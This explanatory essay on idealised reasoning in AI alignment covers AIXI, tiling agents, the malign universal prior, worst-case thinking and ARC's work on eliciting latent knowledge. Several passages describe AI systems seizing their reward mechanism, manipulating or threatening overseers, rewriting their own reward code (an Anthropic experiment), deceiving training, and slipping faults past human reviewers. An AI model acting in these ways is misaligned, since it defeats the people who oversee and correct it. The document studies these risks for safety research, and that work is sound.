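A faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he had no program to run on it. The bounding argument applies the same reasoning to other problems. If nobody can state a program that would solve a problem even on an unlimited computer, then the obstacle is that people do not yet understand what solving it involves, not that their computers are too slow. They also have no practical solution, since an unlimited computer could run that too.

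An unbounded solution is a fully specified program that would work with unlimited computing power. Chess has had one since 1950. The speaker in the MIRI talk had no such program for making diamond, so he thought faster computers would not be enough. We can't infer from an unbounded solution how far away a practical one is, and for chess it took half a century of work to get there.

Failing to find a program is good evidence that we don't understand a problem, but we can't infer much understanding from a program that works. Developers now train neural networks that translate between languages very well, though nobody can write down the rules the networks use. In the same way, a company might produce a well-behaved AI before anybody could specify one, even for a computer with unlimited power. The company would then have to test whether the AI was well behaved without a specification to compare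 it against.

### AIXI, an agent that considers every computable world

Shannon's program has the rules of chess built in. Marcus Hutter wanted to specify an agent, which he called AIXI, that starts without any rules and learns whatever its surroundings require. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) described AIXI as having no adjustable parameters and argued that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

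In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Its goal is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of *m* cycles. It doesn't know how the environment works, so it considers every program that could be generating what it sees. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. AIXI learns by discarding programs that contradict anything it has already seen.

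*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines the whole agent in a one-line formula, which is easier to read when split over two lines. Here *h* is a complete history of actions, observations and rewards, and *U* is a fixed universal computer, which can run any program.

*w*(*h*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), adding up every program *q* that makes *U* output the observations and rewards in *h* when it receives the actions in *h*

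*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) · *w*(*h*)

Each max runs over AIXI's possible actions in one cycle, and each Σ over the observations and rewards that might follow. This is the same backward calculation as in chess, except that it averages over what the world might do instead of taking the opponent's best reply.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs still fit its experience, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and nothing for the right. The longer one predicts nothing for the left and 5 for the right. The expected reward is then 0.89 for the left lever and 0.56 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left. If the longer program predicted 10 instead of 5, the expected reward for the right lever would be 1.11, and AIXI would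 pull it even though the longer program is less likely to be correct.

No computer can run AIXI, which Hutter called its major drawback. Perfect chess needs only a finite computer, though an absurdly large one. Running AIXI would require determining which programs will eventually produce a given output. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. A finite computer can get closer and closer to AIXI's choices, but there is no general way to confirm that it has reached them. "Unlimited computing power" therefore covers two premises, and the one behind AIXI is further from reality than the one behind perfect chess.

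### What the formula made precise

AIXI's formula specifies an agent completely. It adds up the rewards the agent receives, and nothing in it refers to what the person giving them intended, so no one can answer a critic who worries about the agent's behaviour by saying that the designer meant something else. That reply was always available before anyone had specified an agent completely.

Suppose a teacher presses a button that gives a robot 1 point whenever the robot has cleaned a room properly. The robot has 1,000 cycles left and expects a point in 90% of them if it keeps cleaning, or 900 points in total. It could instead spend 5 cycles taking the button from the teacher and then press it itself in each remaining cycle, for 995 points. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would take the button. It could understand that the teacher wanted clean rooms, but this knowledge would affect its choice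 only if it affected the rewards.

Hutter listed manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things AIXI might do, but guessed that it would probably not hack its own reward system, because that would lead to its death and so to less reward in the long run. In the cleaning example, let *p* be the chance that people respond to the theft by switching the robot off for good. Taking the button is then worth 995(1 − *p*), which is more than 900 as long as *p* is below about 9.5%. Hutter and a more worried reader can therefore agree about the agent and disagree only about *p*. This is no reason to relax, because *p* falls as the agent becomes more capable.

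### What the premise hides

AIXI considers only programs that a computer can run, at least in the limited sense of approximating their probabilities from below. AIXI isn't such a program, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his mind.

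A robot running AIXI could learn that a falling anvil crushes whatever is underneath. But it could not represent the anvil stopping the calculation that chooses its actions, because the formula assumes it will keep choosing the best action in every later cycle. A similar problem arises when two AIXI agents meet. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that each agent is then part of the other's environment, so the true environment is not among the worlds that either one considers.

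Assuming unlimited computing power therefore also changes the world the agent has to model. If the agent lives in the world, the world contains an unlimited computer, and the agent can no longer model the world as an ordinary program. Hutter avoided this by placing the agent outside the world. The argument about the teacher's button still holds, because the button, the teacher and the wires are all part of the world. But questions about an agent that changes its own code do not arise in this setup, and those are among the questions alignment researchers most want to answer.

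### Repairing a bad idealisation

An AI that can write software could write its own successor. It would want the successor to keep its goals and pass them on to the next successor. Researchers at MIRI called this the tiling agents problem, because each agent has to fit the next like a tile.

With unlimited computing power, an agent can easily decide whether to approve a successor. It simulates the successor exactly, looks at the consequences of everything the successor would do, and approves it if they are good. We learn almost nothing from this, because an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly. Each successor must therefore be smaller than the last, whereas people usually want a successor to be more capable. If a simulation takes 10% more memory than the thing it simulates, the eighth successor has less than half the memory of the original.

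In response, the researchers required that the agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. People often predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A woman can be sure that a chess program will beat her without knowing any of its moves in advance, and if she could predict them all, she would play as well as the program.

In the next model, the agent has unlimited time to search for mathematical proofs and acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. Its successor has the same rule and axioms. To approve the successor, the agent tries to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013) explains why this fails. The logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove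 *P*, then *P* is true" only if it can already prove *P*. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which the general proof was meant to make unnecessary. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can only approve one with weaker axioms still.

Each successor is again more limited than the agent that built it, but this time more computing power doesn't help, so the model has revealed a difficulty that isn't about speed. The difficulty may arise only in formal proof. An agent that reasons with probabilities might not need complete trust in itself, and no existing AI system chooses its actions by proving theorems. But we can now ask anyone who thinks probabilities solve the problem to show how, which we couldn't do while the model allowed exact simulation.

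The first model failed because it no longer contained the confusing part of the problem, which was trusting something you can't predict. One warning sign of this is that the solution comes too easily. A model can also fail because the confusing part has been put into an undefined term. To protect AIXI from anvils, somebody might define the value of an action as its expected reward plus *D*, where *D* is the expected value of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware. No computer, however fast, could run this formula unless someone explained how to compute *D*, even though the formula looks complete. Similarly, a chess theorist of Poe's day could have written "choose the move with the greatest goodness" without getting any closer to building a chess machine. Shannon also uses a symbol for the true value of a position, but he gives a procedure for computing it.

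In both cases the remedy is to state what is missing and make it a requirement for the next attempt. This takes some discipline, because nobody can run the program and discover the omission when it crashes.

### Can more computing power make things worse?

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020), John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, compared the method to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver thinks about roads first and ignores petrol stations, because they are plentiful. Wentworth argued that computing power and data are also becoming cheap, and that with enough of both we know how to make the best possible predictions. He concluded that we should ask what would still go wrong with an AI that predicted as well as possible, because those are the hard problems. He added that data scientists have a similar experience, since the difficult part of their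 work is usually turning what a client wants into a prediction problem.

In a comment, Donald Hobson gave a different reason for the premise. He thought it had less to do with which parts of a problem are hard than with which can be solved before the rest. He also expected good finite algorithms to approach some simple ideal as they improve, and the ideal is often easier to find than the algorithms. For example, trying every possible setting of a neural network is a simpler idea than the method engineers use to train one. Shannon's exhaustive search fits Hobson's description well, since later chess programs kept its structure.

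Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected that some failures might appear only with more computing power. His example was the argument that the universal prior, the weighting by program length that AIXI uses, is malign. Paul Christiano set out this argument in "What does the universal prior actually look like?" (2016). The weighting does not depend on how long a program runs, so a short program can describe the laws of an entire universe and simulate it for billions of years, during which intelligent beings might evolve. They might realise that somebody elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and arrange for the part of their universe that the program outputs to match that person's observations. They would predict accurately until their program had gained enough weight, then make one false prediction that served their purposes.

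The argument depends largely on whether such a program is shorter than an honest one. The honest program has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe to find the camera whose images it predicts. The beings could write their output somewhere that takes very few bits to specify. If this made their program 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have 1,024 times the weight. But nobody can compute these lengths, and the argument also assumes that the beings would want to interfere and could work out what to send.

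The known guarantees for ideal prediction are only partly reassuring. When the data follow a definite rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most about the length in bits of the shortest program for that rule. For a 1,000-bit program, that could mean hundreds of errors. The guarantee also doesn't determine when they occur, so one could fall on a question where a single error does serious harm, such as whether a new drug is safe.

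This looks like a counterexample to the bounding argument, since simulated universes are not a problem for a predictor on an ordinary computer. Wentworth replied that we are allowed to use unlimited computing power but don't have to. If one ideal algorithm has a problem that another avoids, the problem is easy in the ideal setting. For example, we could use an unlimited computer to run a predictor that ignores programs with long running times. A problem is a good candidate for a hard one only when nobody knows a way around it even with unlimited resources.

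The reply successfully defends the bounding argument but weakens the original post, which proposed finding the hard problems by examining one particular kind of ideal predictor. Maxwell had asked whether such a failure would affect any algorithm as it grew, or only this one. We don't know which is true of the malign prior.

The reply also fails if opponents have the same advantage, as the poisoners did in the world of fully truthful AI. Thieves with unlimited computing power could break the ordinary encryption that protects a company's AI code. A hostile AI is also an opponent, so the designer would have to limit how much computing power it gets.

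The method also misses some hard problems. With an unlimited computer, a company could test a program on every input up to a million characters long, so checking software would look easy. In reality no company can do this, and a missed error may cause a disaster. The electric car in Wentworth's own post is a good comparison, because its driver has to think about charging stations from the start.

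### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, but the choice of language has a limited effect on prediction. If a 200-bit program translates one language into another, changing languages adds at most 200 bits to any program's length, and so adds at most a fixed amount to the bound on prediction errors.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such protection. One of their examples is a "dogmatic" prior. For any habit that a computer could follow, such as sitting still, one can choose a programming language in which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but never rewards it again after it does anything else.

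In their construction, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to this punishing world and the rest to the usual mixture of worlds. If ε is 0.1, the punishing world gets 91%. Doing something new is then worth at most 0.09, so an agent that expects an average reward of 0.3 from sitting still will keep doing so. Experience can't correct it, because both hypotheses predict the same events as long as it obeys. In a task where the agent has to guess the next bit of a sequence, a bad enough language can make AIXI keep guessing only one bit in three correctly, while tossing a coin would get half right.

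Leike and Hutter also reconsidered Hutter's earlier claim that AIXI is optimal, which rested partly on the fact that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They proved that every agent has this property, even one that never moves, because for any behaviour there is a computable world that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of language, which undermined Hutter's claim to have found an agent without adjustable parameters.

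They describe the languages in their proofs as unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural language for this purpose. We could require the language to have a short translator into some standard language, but then we would have to choose the standard. Forcing the agent to explore removes the dependence on the choice of language in the very long run, but the agent will then sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous.

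*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as a reference point, but makes the more careful claim that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, the beliefs it starts with. Other agents can earn more reward in some environments. Unlimited computing power lets an agent work out what follows from its initial beliefs, but someone still has to choose those beliefs.

### From ideal agents to real ones

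Some programs are based directly on AIXI. Hutter reported in 2012 that one approximation had learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and the arcade game Pacman without being told the rules. He added that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games by trial and error. Within three years DeepMind had a program that learned dozens of them, but it used neural networks and did not weight programs by length. DeepMind's researchers shared Hutter's aim of a single general learner, but AIXI's method was of little use to them.

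The warning about rewards has held up better. In a 2024 experiment, "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", Anthropic trained language models on tasks where they could earn reward by flattery and small deceptions. In well under 1% of trials, the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward. This confirms that a trained system can do what the cleaning robot did, though in conditions Anthropic designed to encourage it. We can't use AIXI's formula to predict how often it will happen elsewhere, because real models don't maximise reward perfectly and may not be aiming at reward at all.

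Ideal prediction has a closer connection with today's language models. A model that learns to predict text from many sources is approximating a weighted mixture of those sources, and with a suitable choice of sources the ideal version is the predictor inside AIXI. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what remains of the ideal predictor's guarantees when a model comes close to it without matching it. Let *w* be the probability that a training sequence comes from a particular source, and let η be the model's average shortfall over a whole sequence, measured in bits. The model's total squared error on that source is then at most about

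1.1 × (log₂(1/*w*) + η/*w*)

The first term is the loss from having to recognise the source, which even a perfect predictor incurs. The second is the loss from the approximation. With a shortfall of 0.01 bits, the limits are as follows.

| How common the source is in training | Cost of recognising it | Cost of the approximation | Limit on total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3 | 0.08 | 3.4 |
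| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 10.24 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 10,486 | about 11,500 |

Li and Teng also prove that errors of roughly this size can occur. A model could guess at random for the 10,000 characters after an opening that the ideal predictor expects only once in a million sequences, and its average performance would hardly change. On a source that always begins with that opening, the model would fail every time. Averaged over all the sources, the extra error is no larger than a small multiple of η.

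This resembles Norton's stretched ball, where the infinite case had a property that no finite case had. For any single source, the extra error approaches zero as η shrinks, yet however small η becomes, there are infinitely many sources on which some model with that shortfall does very badly. The theorem concerns the worst model of a given average quality, and training may not produce anything like it. Still, a model with a good average score could fail seriously in rare situations. Li and Teng suggest adding training data from important rare sources, which raises *w* for those sources.

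The boundary between agent and world has been harder to repair. Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct change, in which AIXI treats its own actions as part of the history it has to explain rather than as free choices made from outside. They then considered a world that returns each action as the reward, so that doing 1 earns 1 and doing 0 earns 0. Although this pattern is simple, there is a sequence of actions for which the modified agent never becomes confident that it will continue. An adversary has to choose the sequence, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce it on its own. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to one fixes the problem in every world without randomness, but whether it does so in worlds with randomness is still unknown.

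Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that uses reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device, and that answer at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With such a device, an agent like AIXI can belong to the same class as the worlds it considers, so two such agents can reason about each other. The agent still has unlimited computing power, however, so it would gain nothing from a faster processor. Wyeth and Hutter call the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious limitation because it is unclear how such a model would apply to an AI that repeatedly improves itself.

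Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in the other direction in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a pattern of bits inside the computation that makes up its world, so damage from an anvil or changes to its code pose no special difficulty. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

A fourth design, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future behaviour and plans only one step ahead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that Self-AIXI's inventors relied on unjustified assumptions when they tried to prove that it eventually acts optimally. The proposed repair is to make the agent act randomly in a small fraction of cycles, which makes it provably close to optimal in the long run. The proof depends on these random actions, and even at a rate of one in a thousand, the agent takes about a thousand of them in a million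 cycles. They are harmless in noughts and crosses, but a robot could break itself before it learns to act well.

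## What is learned by assuming that whatever can go wrong will?

A worst-case assumption supposes that whatever is unknown turns out as badly as it could. This makes a task harder, so a safety measure that works under the assumption will also work in milder cases. A measure that fails under it may still work in nearly all other cases. Assuming unlimited computing power has the opposite effect, because it makes a task easier, and a method that fails even with that help will also fail in reality.

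People assume the worst for quite different reasons. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguished these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) after noticing that he had confused two of them.

### Opponents and bad luck

Suppose ten good engineers check every change an AI system proposes to a company's software. Of a million changes it could propose, one would do serious harm and get past all ten. A system that chose at random would almost never propose that change, but a misaligned system looking for a way past the engineers would propose exactly that one, and their excellent record on ordinary changes would not help them catch it.

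Shlegeris thinks worst-case reasoning is right when something is working against us in this way. He agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had urged alignment researchers to adopt a security mindset, the habit of asking how an intelligent attacker could make a system fail. In "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia" (2017), Yudkowsky distinguished this from defending against every attack one can think of. An ordinarily cautious engineer locks away the file of users' passwords, while one with a security mindset stores only scrambled versions that are very hard to reverse, so that a theft of the file would do much less harm.

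Bad outcomes can also be likely without an opponent. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) that there are more ways for this process to produce a deceptive model than a reliably aligned one. A deceptive model behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal. They did not claim that gradient descent tries to produce such models.

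The difference matters when a remedy is only partial. Suppose a training process is equally likely to produce any of 100 models, 20 of which would pass every test and then do harm. If a researcher changes the training so that 18 of the 20 can no longer occur, the chance of a harmful model falls from 20% to 2 in 82, or about 2.4%. But if a misaligned system is already running and can get round its tests in 20 ways, blocking 18 of them achieves very little, because it can use either of the other two. Shlegeris had been treating the first situation like the second. In training, the risk depends on how common harmful models are among those that could be produced, because a model that is never produced can't do anything.

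### Assuming the worst without expecting it

Cryptographers who design a private messaging system assume that an eavesdropper intercepts every message, even though they don't believe this happens to most messages. A system that stays private under that assumption will also stay private under easier conditions, and if they can't build one, they learn that users need some other protection. Alignment researchers do the same when they look for training methods that would work even if nobody could interpret a model's inner workings. They may expect good interpretability tools, but they want a method that doesn't rely on them, so their assumption isn't evidence that the worst case is likely.

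Another reason concerns where extra work does most good. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success follows a logistic curve,

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(*d* − *a*))

where *a* is the progress made on alignment and *d* is the difficulty of the problem. The slope of this curve is *P*(1 − *P*), which is largest when *P* is one half. An extra 0.1 of progress adds about 2.5 percentage points if the chance of catastrophe is 50%, but only about 0.1 if it is 1% or 99%.

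Suppose a researcher gives an 80% probability to an easy world, where the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and 20% to a hard one, where it is 50%. Work that helps only in the hard world adds 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5 points, while work that helps only in the easy world adds 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. She should therefore prepare for the hard world, even though she thinks it four times less likely. By the same reasoning, a pessimist who expects a 99% chance of catastrophe should prepare for a better world than she expects. The reasoning therefore favours work on cases where the outcome could go either way, and never on the very worst case. The answer also changes if many other people are already working on the hard world.

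Shlegeris also describes "Murphyjitsu", which means trying to prevent many mishaps that are each unlikely. In his example, a terrorist joins the team that labels an AI system's training data and poisons the data. He doesn't expect this to happen, but thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If they were independent and each had a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

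His last reason, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people tend to plan too optimistically. A company that allowed a month for each of its last five safety reviews, and needed three months every time, should expect the sixth to overrun. This is a reason to add roughly the usual overrun to the estimate, which is a much smaller correction than assuming the worst.

Mary Phuong suggested sorting these reasons by asking when we should believe that things will go badly, and when we should merely concentrate on the cases where they do. Someone who confuses the two may defend a useful research exercise as a prediction, or dismiss a real danger as only an exercise.

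| Reason for assuming the worst | Is the bad case likely, on this view? | What would defeat the reason |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent is choosing | Yes, if the opponent can find it | There is no opponent, or no bad option within its reach |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Yes | A better count of the possibilities |
| The solution should be general | Not necessarily | A proof that no solution can be that general |
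| Extra work does most good there | Not necessarily | Evidence that the same work would do more good elsewhere |
| Many small risks add up | Each one is unlikely, but one of them may well happen | A small total, or very expensive precautions |
| People plan too optimistically | Things will probably go worse than planned | A record of accurate plans |

### The simplest case to think about

A reader of Shlegeris's essay added that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one. The only simpler assumption is that the problem never arises. If a clerk has to find one file in an unsorted pile of 1,000, we know at once that she will have to look at 1,000 files at most. To work out the average, we have to know which files people ask for and where those tend to be in the pile.

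Another reader replied that in machine learning, assuming the worst about everything usually makes a problem impossible. If the future may differ from the past in any way at all, no method can learn to predict it. A researcher therefore has to choose what to assume the worst about, and there are many options. A third reader thought the right choice of goal could help. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in every possible world, but it may be possible to guarantee that a robot won't deliberately kill its owner.

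Both sides have a point, because the worst case can be the easiest to analyse but also the hardest to handle. It takes no effort to work out that the clerk will need at most 1,000 looks, but an office that promised to find every file within 20 looks could not keep its promise.

### Proposals and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, turned worst-case reasoning into a research method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) demonstrates the method on an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system operates the building's devices. One part of the system, the predictor, takes footage from a camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the system carries out the actions with the best-looking prediction.

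Many of these series are too complicated for people to follow. One might make the camera show the diamond safely in place and then let a thief take it, so the predicted footage would look perfect. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor's calculations must represent the tampering somewhere. The problem is to train another part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

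The research is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which that training could produce a reporter that gives false answers. The world can be very unlikely, but it must be coherent, and the reporter's answer must be plainly false even though the predictor's own calculations contain the true one. The builder may try to show that the world is inconsistent, or that the training would produce an honest reporter there. If that fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

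In the first round, the builder proposes training the reporter only on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hopes that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of possible facts whose probabilities depend on one another. Training could then produce either of two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" looks up the facts in the predictor's network that correspond to the diamond being in the room. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. Both give the same answers in easy cases, so they do equally well in training. When a thief fools the camera, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

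The builder then revises the proposal so that a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training and is penalised for it.

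The breaker responds with a better simulator, a reporter that draws the best possible conclusions from everything people understand. It checks all 100 weaknesses, finds number 9, and does as well in training as the direct translator. Later, the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the reporter answers that nothing is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues then consider giving the people AI assistants that teach them more about the world, and penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. They find counterexamples to these proposals too, though they cannot rule out that some version of the penalty on slowness would work.

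Each counterexample proves that success in training doesn't guarantee honest answers. One coherent case is enough to prove this, as with the traffic paradox. The counterexamples don't prove that training would probably produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and that the hope behind the first proposal seems plausible at first sight.

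Both of the situations that Shlegeris had confused occur in the SmartVault. The search for good-looking actions will pick a rare way of fooling the camera if that produces the best footage, so a single such way can cause trouble. Training the reporter usually has no such bias, so the risk there depends on how often it produces a simulator. The exception is when people mislabel some of the training cases, because a simulator will reproduce their mistakes and score better than an honest translator.

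### Does the method reject too much?

An engineer could fairly object that the method rejects strategies that would work. Real neural networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets. If training on easy cases produced an honest reporter 99 times in 100, ARC would still have rejected that strategy in the first round. The method also doesn't distinguish between a strategy that fails in one strange world and one that fails everywhere.

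Christiano and colleagues reply that a strategy that works today may stop working soon after AI systems surpass people, with little warning and too little time to find another. They would rather look for one that works however capable the systems become. They also think real systems probably reason partly in ways similar to a Bayes net, and that it would be odd for a strategy to work on a messy system but fail on a simple one. And they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

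The first of these replies is a prediction about how AI will develop, so it needs its own evidence. The point about messy systems is persuasive but not conclusive. Christiano grants in *My research methodology* that a bigger and messier model is more likely to contain some part that people can easily understand. One readable sign might be enough to detect tampering, so the mess might help.

Rejected ideas can still be useful, however. Christiano and colleagues expect that a practical attempt would use many of them, and knowing how an idea can fail helps experimenters decide what to look for. In the essay on his methodology, Christiano gave a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that only experiments will matter. Even if the method succeeds, he expects convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a way the strategy could go wrong, rather than a proof of safety.

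A different objection is that the breaker can never lose. One reader pointed out that you can always imagine a network has learned some rule that fails in a situation nobody considered. Christiano answered that he asks for details, such as what the rule is and why it leads to disaster, until the story collapses or he is satisfied that somebody could fill in the rest. For example, he once imagined a model that predicts the world by simulating physics in fine detail, but the story collapsed when he realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He repaired it by giving the model a coarser description of the world that people would still find alien. But he admits that knowing when to stop asking takes judgement, so two careful people could disagree about who has won a round.

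### From latent knowledge to better estimates

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. ARC has since moved on to other questions. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the change and says that the original problem made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

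The new aim is to estimate how often a model would do something disastrous without waiting to see it happen. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a disaster that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million inputs in all.

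ARC's researchers conjecture that every network has a short explanation that a program could use to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. They call this the matching sampling principle. The program may not assume that inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs and the available explanation implies an average output of 0. The program tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but this program puts it at about 0.0001, because it changes its estimate only for the inputs it has checked. If the network always outputs 1, the researchers expect that an explanation for this exists, and the program needs that explanation to get the right answer.

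The principle covers every network, including the worst, but the clearest progress so far concerns typical ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports a method that beats sampling on networks with random weights. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for these networks. Trained networks are not random, so ARC hopes to describe their structure well enough that each counts as a typical member of some narrower class, but it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

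Worst-case reasoning still shapes ARC's work. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that examining it reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. If a trained network were scrambled this way, no analysis of it would work, so ARC plans to watch networks while they are training. ARC is also willing to use ordinary sampling to learn what questions users ask, because nothing has optimised the world to fool its researchers, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. This is Shlegeris's distinction between an opponent and bad luck. Work on detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, the part of the programme closest to the SmartVault, is mostly on hold.

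Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he presents its research as a backup in case existing methods fail before AI broadly surpasses people, and he puts the chance of this failure at 20–30%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and guesses that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. The case for the research in 2021 rested largely on wanting a strategy that works in every situation, whereas the 2026 case rests on expected benefit, so a critic can challenge it by disputing his estimates.

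### When the worst case and the expected case disagree

A company is about to install a software update written by an AI system. A spot check costs $1,000 but misses a certain kind of fault that would cost the company $200,000. A full review costs $10,000 and always finds that kind of fault. The engineers estimate a 2% chance that the update has such a fault.

| | If the update is sound (98%) | If it is faulty (2%) | Expected cost | Worst cost |
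|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check | $1,000 | $201,000 | $5,000 | $201,000 |
| Full review | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The company would choose the spot check if it planned for the expected case, but the full review if it planned for the worst case. If faults are accidents and the company installs 100 such updates a year, the spot check is the better policy. It will miss about two faults a year but still save the company about $500,000 on average.

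The full review has the lower expected cost once the chance of a fault exceeds 4.5%. If somebody who knows how the company checks its updates can plant a fault, the chance rises from 2% to nearly 100% whenever the company relies on spot checks, so both ways of planning lead to the full review. They also lead to it if the engineers don't trust their 2% estimate and think the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The average is then 5.5%, and the expected cost of a spot check rises to $12,000.

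The size of the loss can also change the answer. A company that would go bankrupt after one fault can't rely on its losses averaging out over time. At a 2% chance of a fault, the full review is worth its price if bankruptcy would be as bad as losing more than $450,000.

Planning for the worst case ignores probability, so it depends heavily on which possibilities people include. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a reviewer leaks the company's code, at a cost of $500,000. This adds 50 cents to the expected cost of a full review but raises the worst-case cost to $510,000, so anyone planning for the worst should switch to the spot check. To avoid this, the company would have to dismiss the leak as too unlikely to matter, which means relying on probabilities.

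## Can a scenario in which a government chooses wisely guide one that may not?

People who advise governments often assume that the government will take their advice and carry it out well, since there is little point in writing a plan for a reader who is sure to ignore it. But a real government may adopt only half of a plan, or adopt all of it and lose interest after the next election. A plan that would be excellent for a wise government could then do harm.

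The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a plan of this kind. The American non-profit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, how the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls its main story Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for company managers, reports that the group gives Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening and gives 25–50% to Plan D, in which companies keep racing at nearly full speed.

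Plan A is therefore a counterfactual premise for its writers, but unlike most people who use such premises, they hope to make it true.

### What the story assumes and what it argues for

In the branch of the story where companies keep racing, AI overtakes the best human experts late in 2030 and becomes superintelligent within months. Under Plan A, AI overtakes the experts about five years later, then takes about five more years to become superintelligent.

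In Hamamoto's scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes an agreement to China, which accepts. The owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while the two governments set up better checks. Most other countries join within the year. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles: governments slow AI down whenever safety requires it, companies publish almost all their research, firms in many countries get close to the frontier, and progress comes mainly from larger data centres instead of cleverer algorithms. The last principle is there because governments can switch off a data centre, but nobody can take back an algorithm. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field. Governments hold it at that level until 2040 while researchers use it to work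 on alignment, and then let it advance further.

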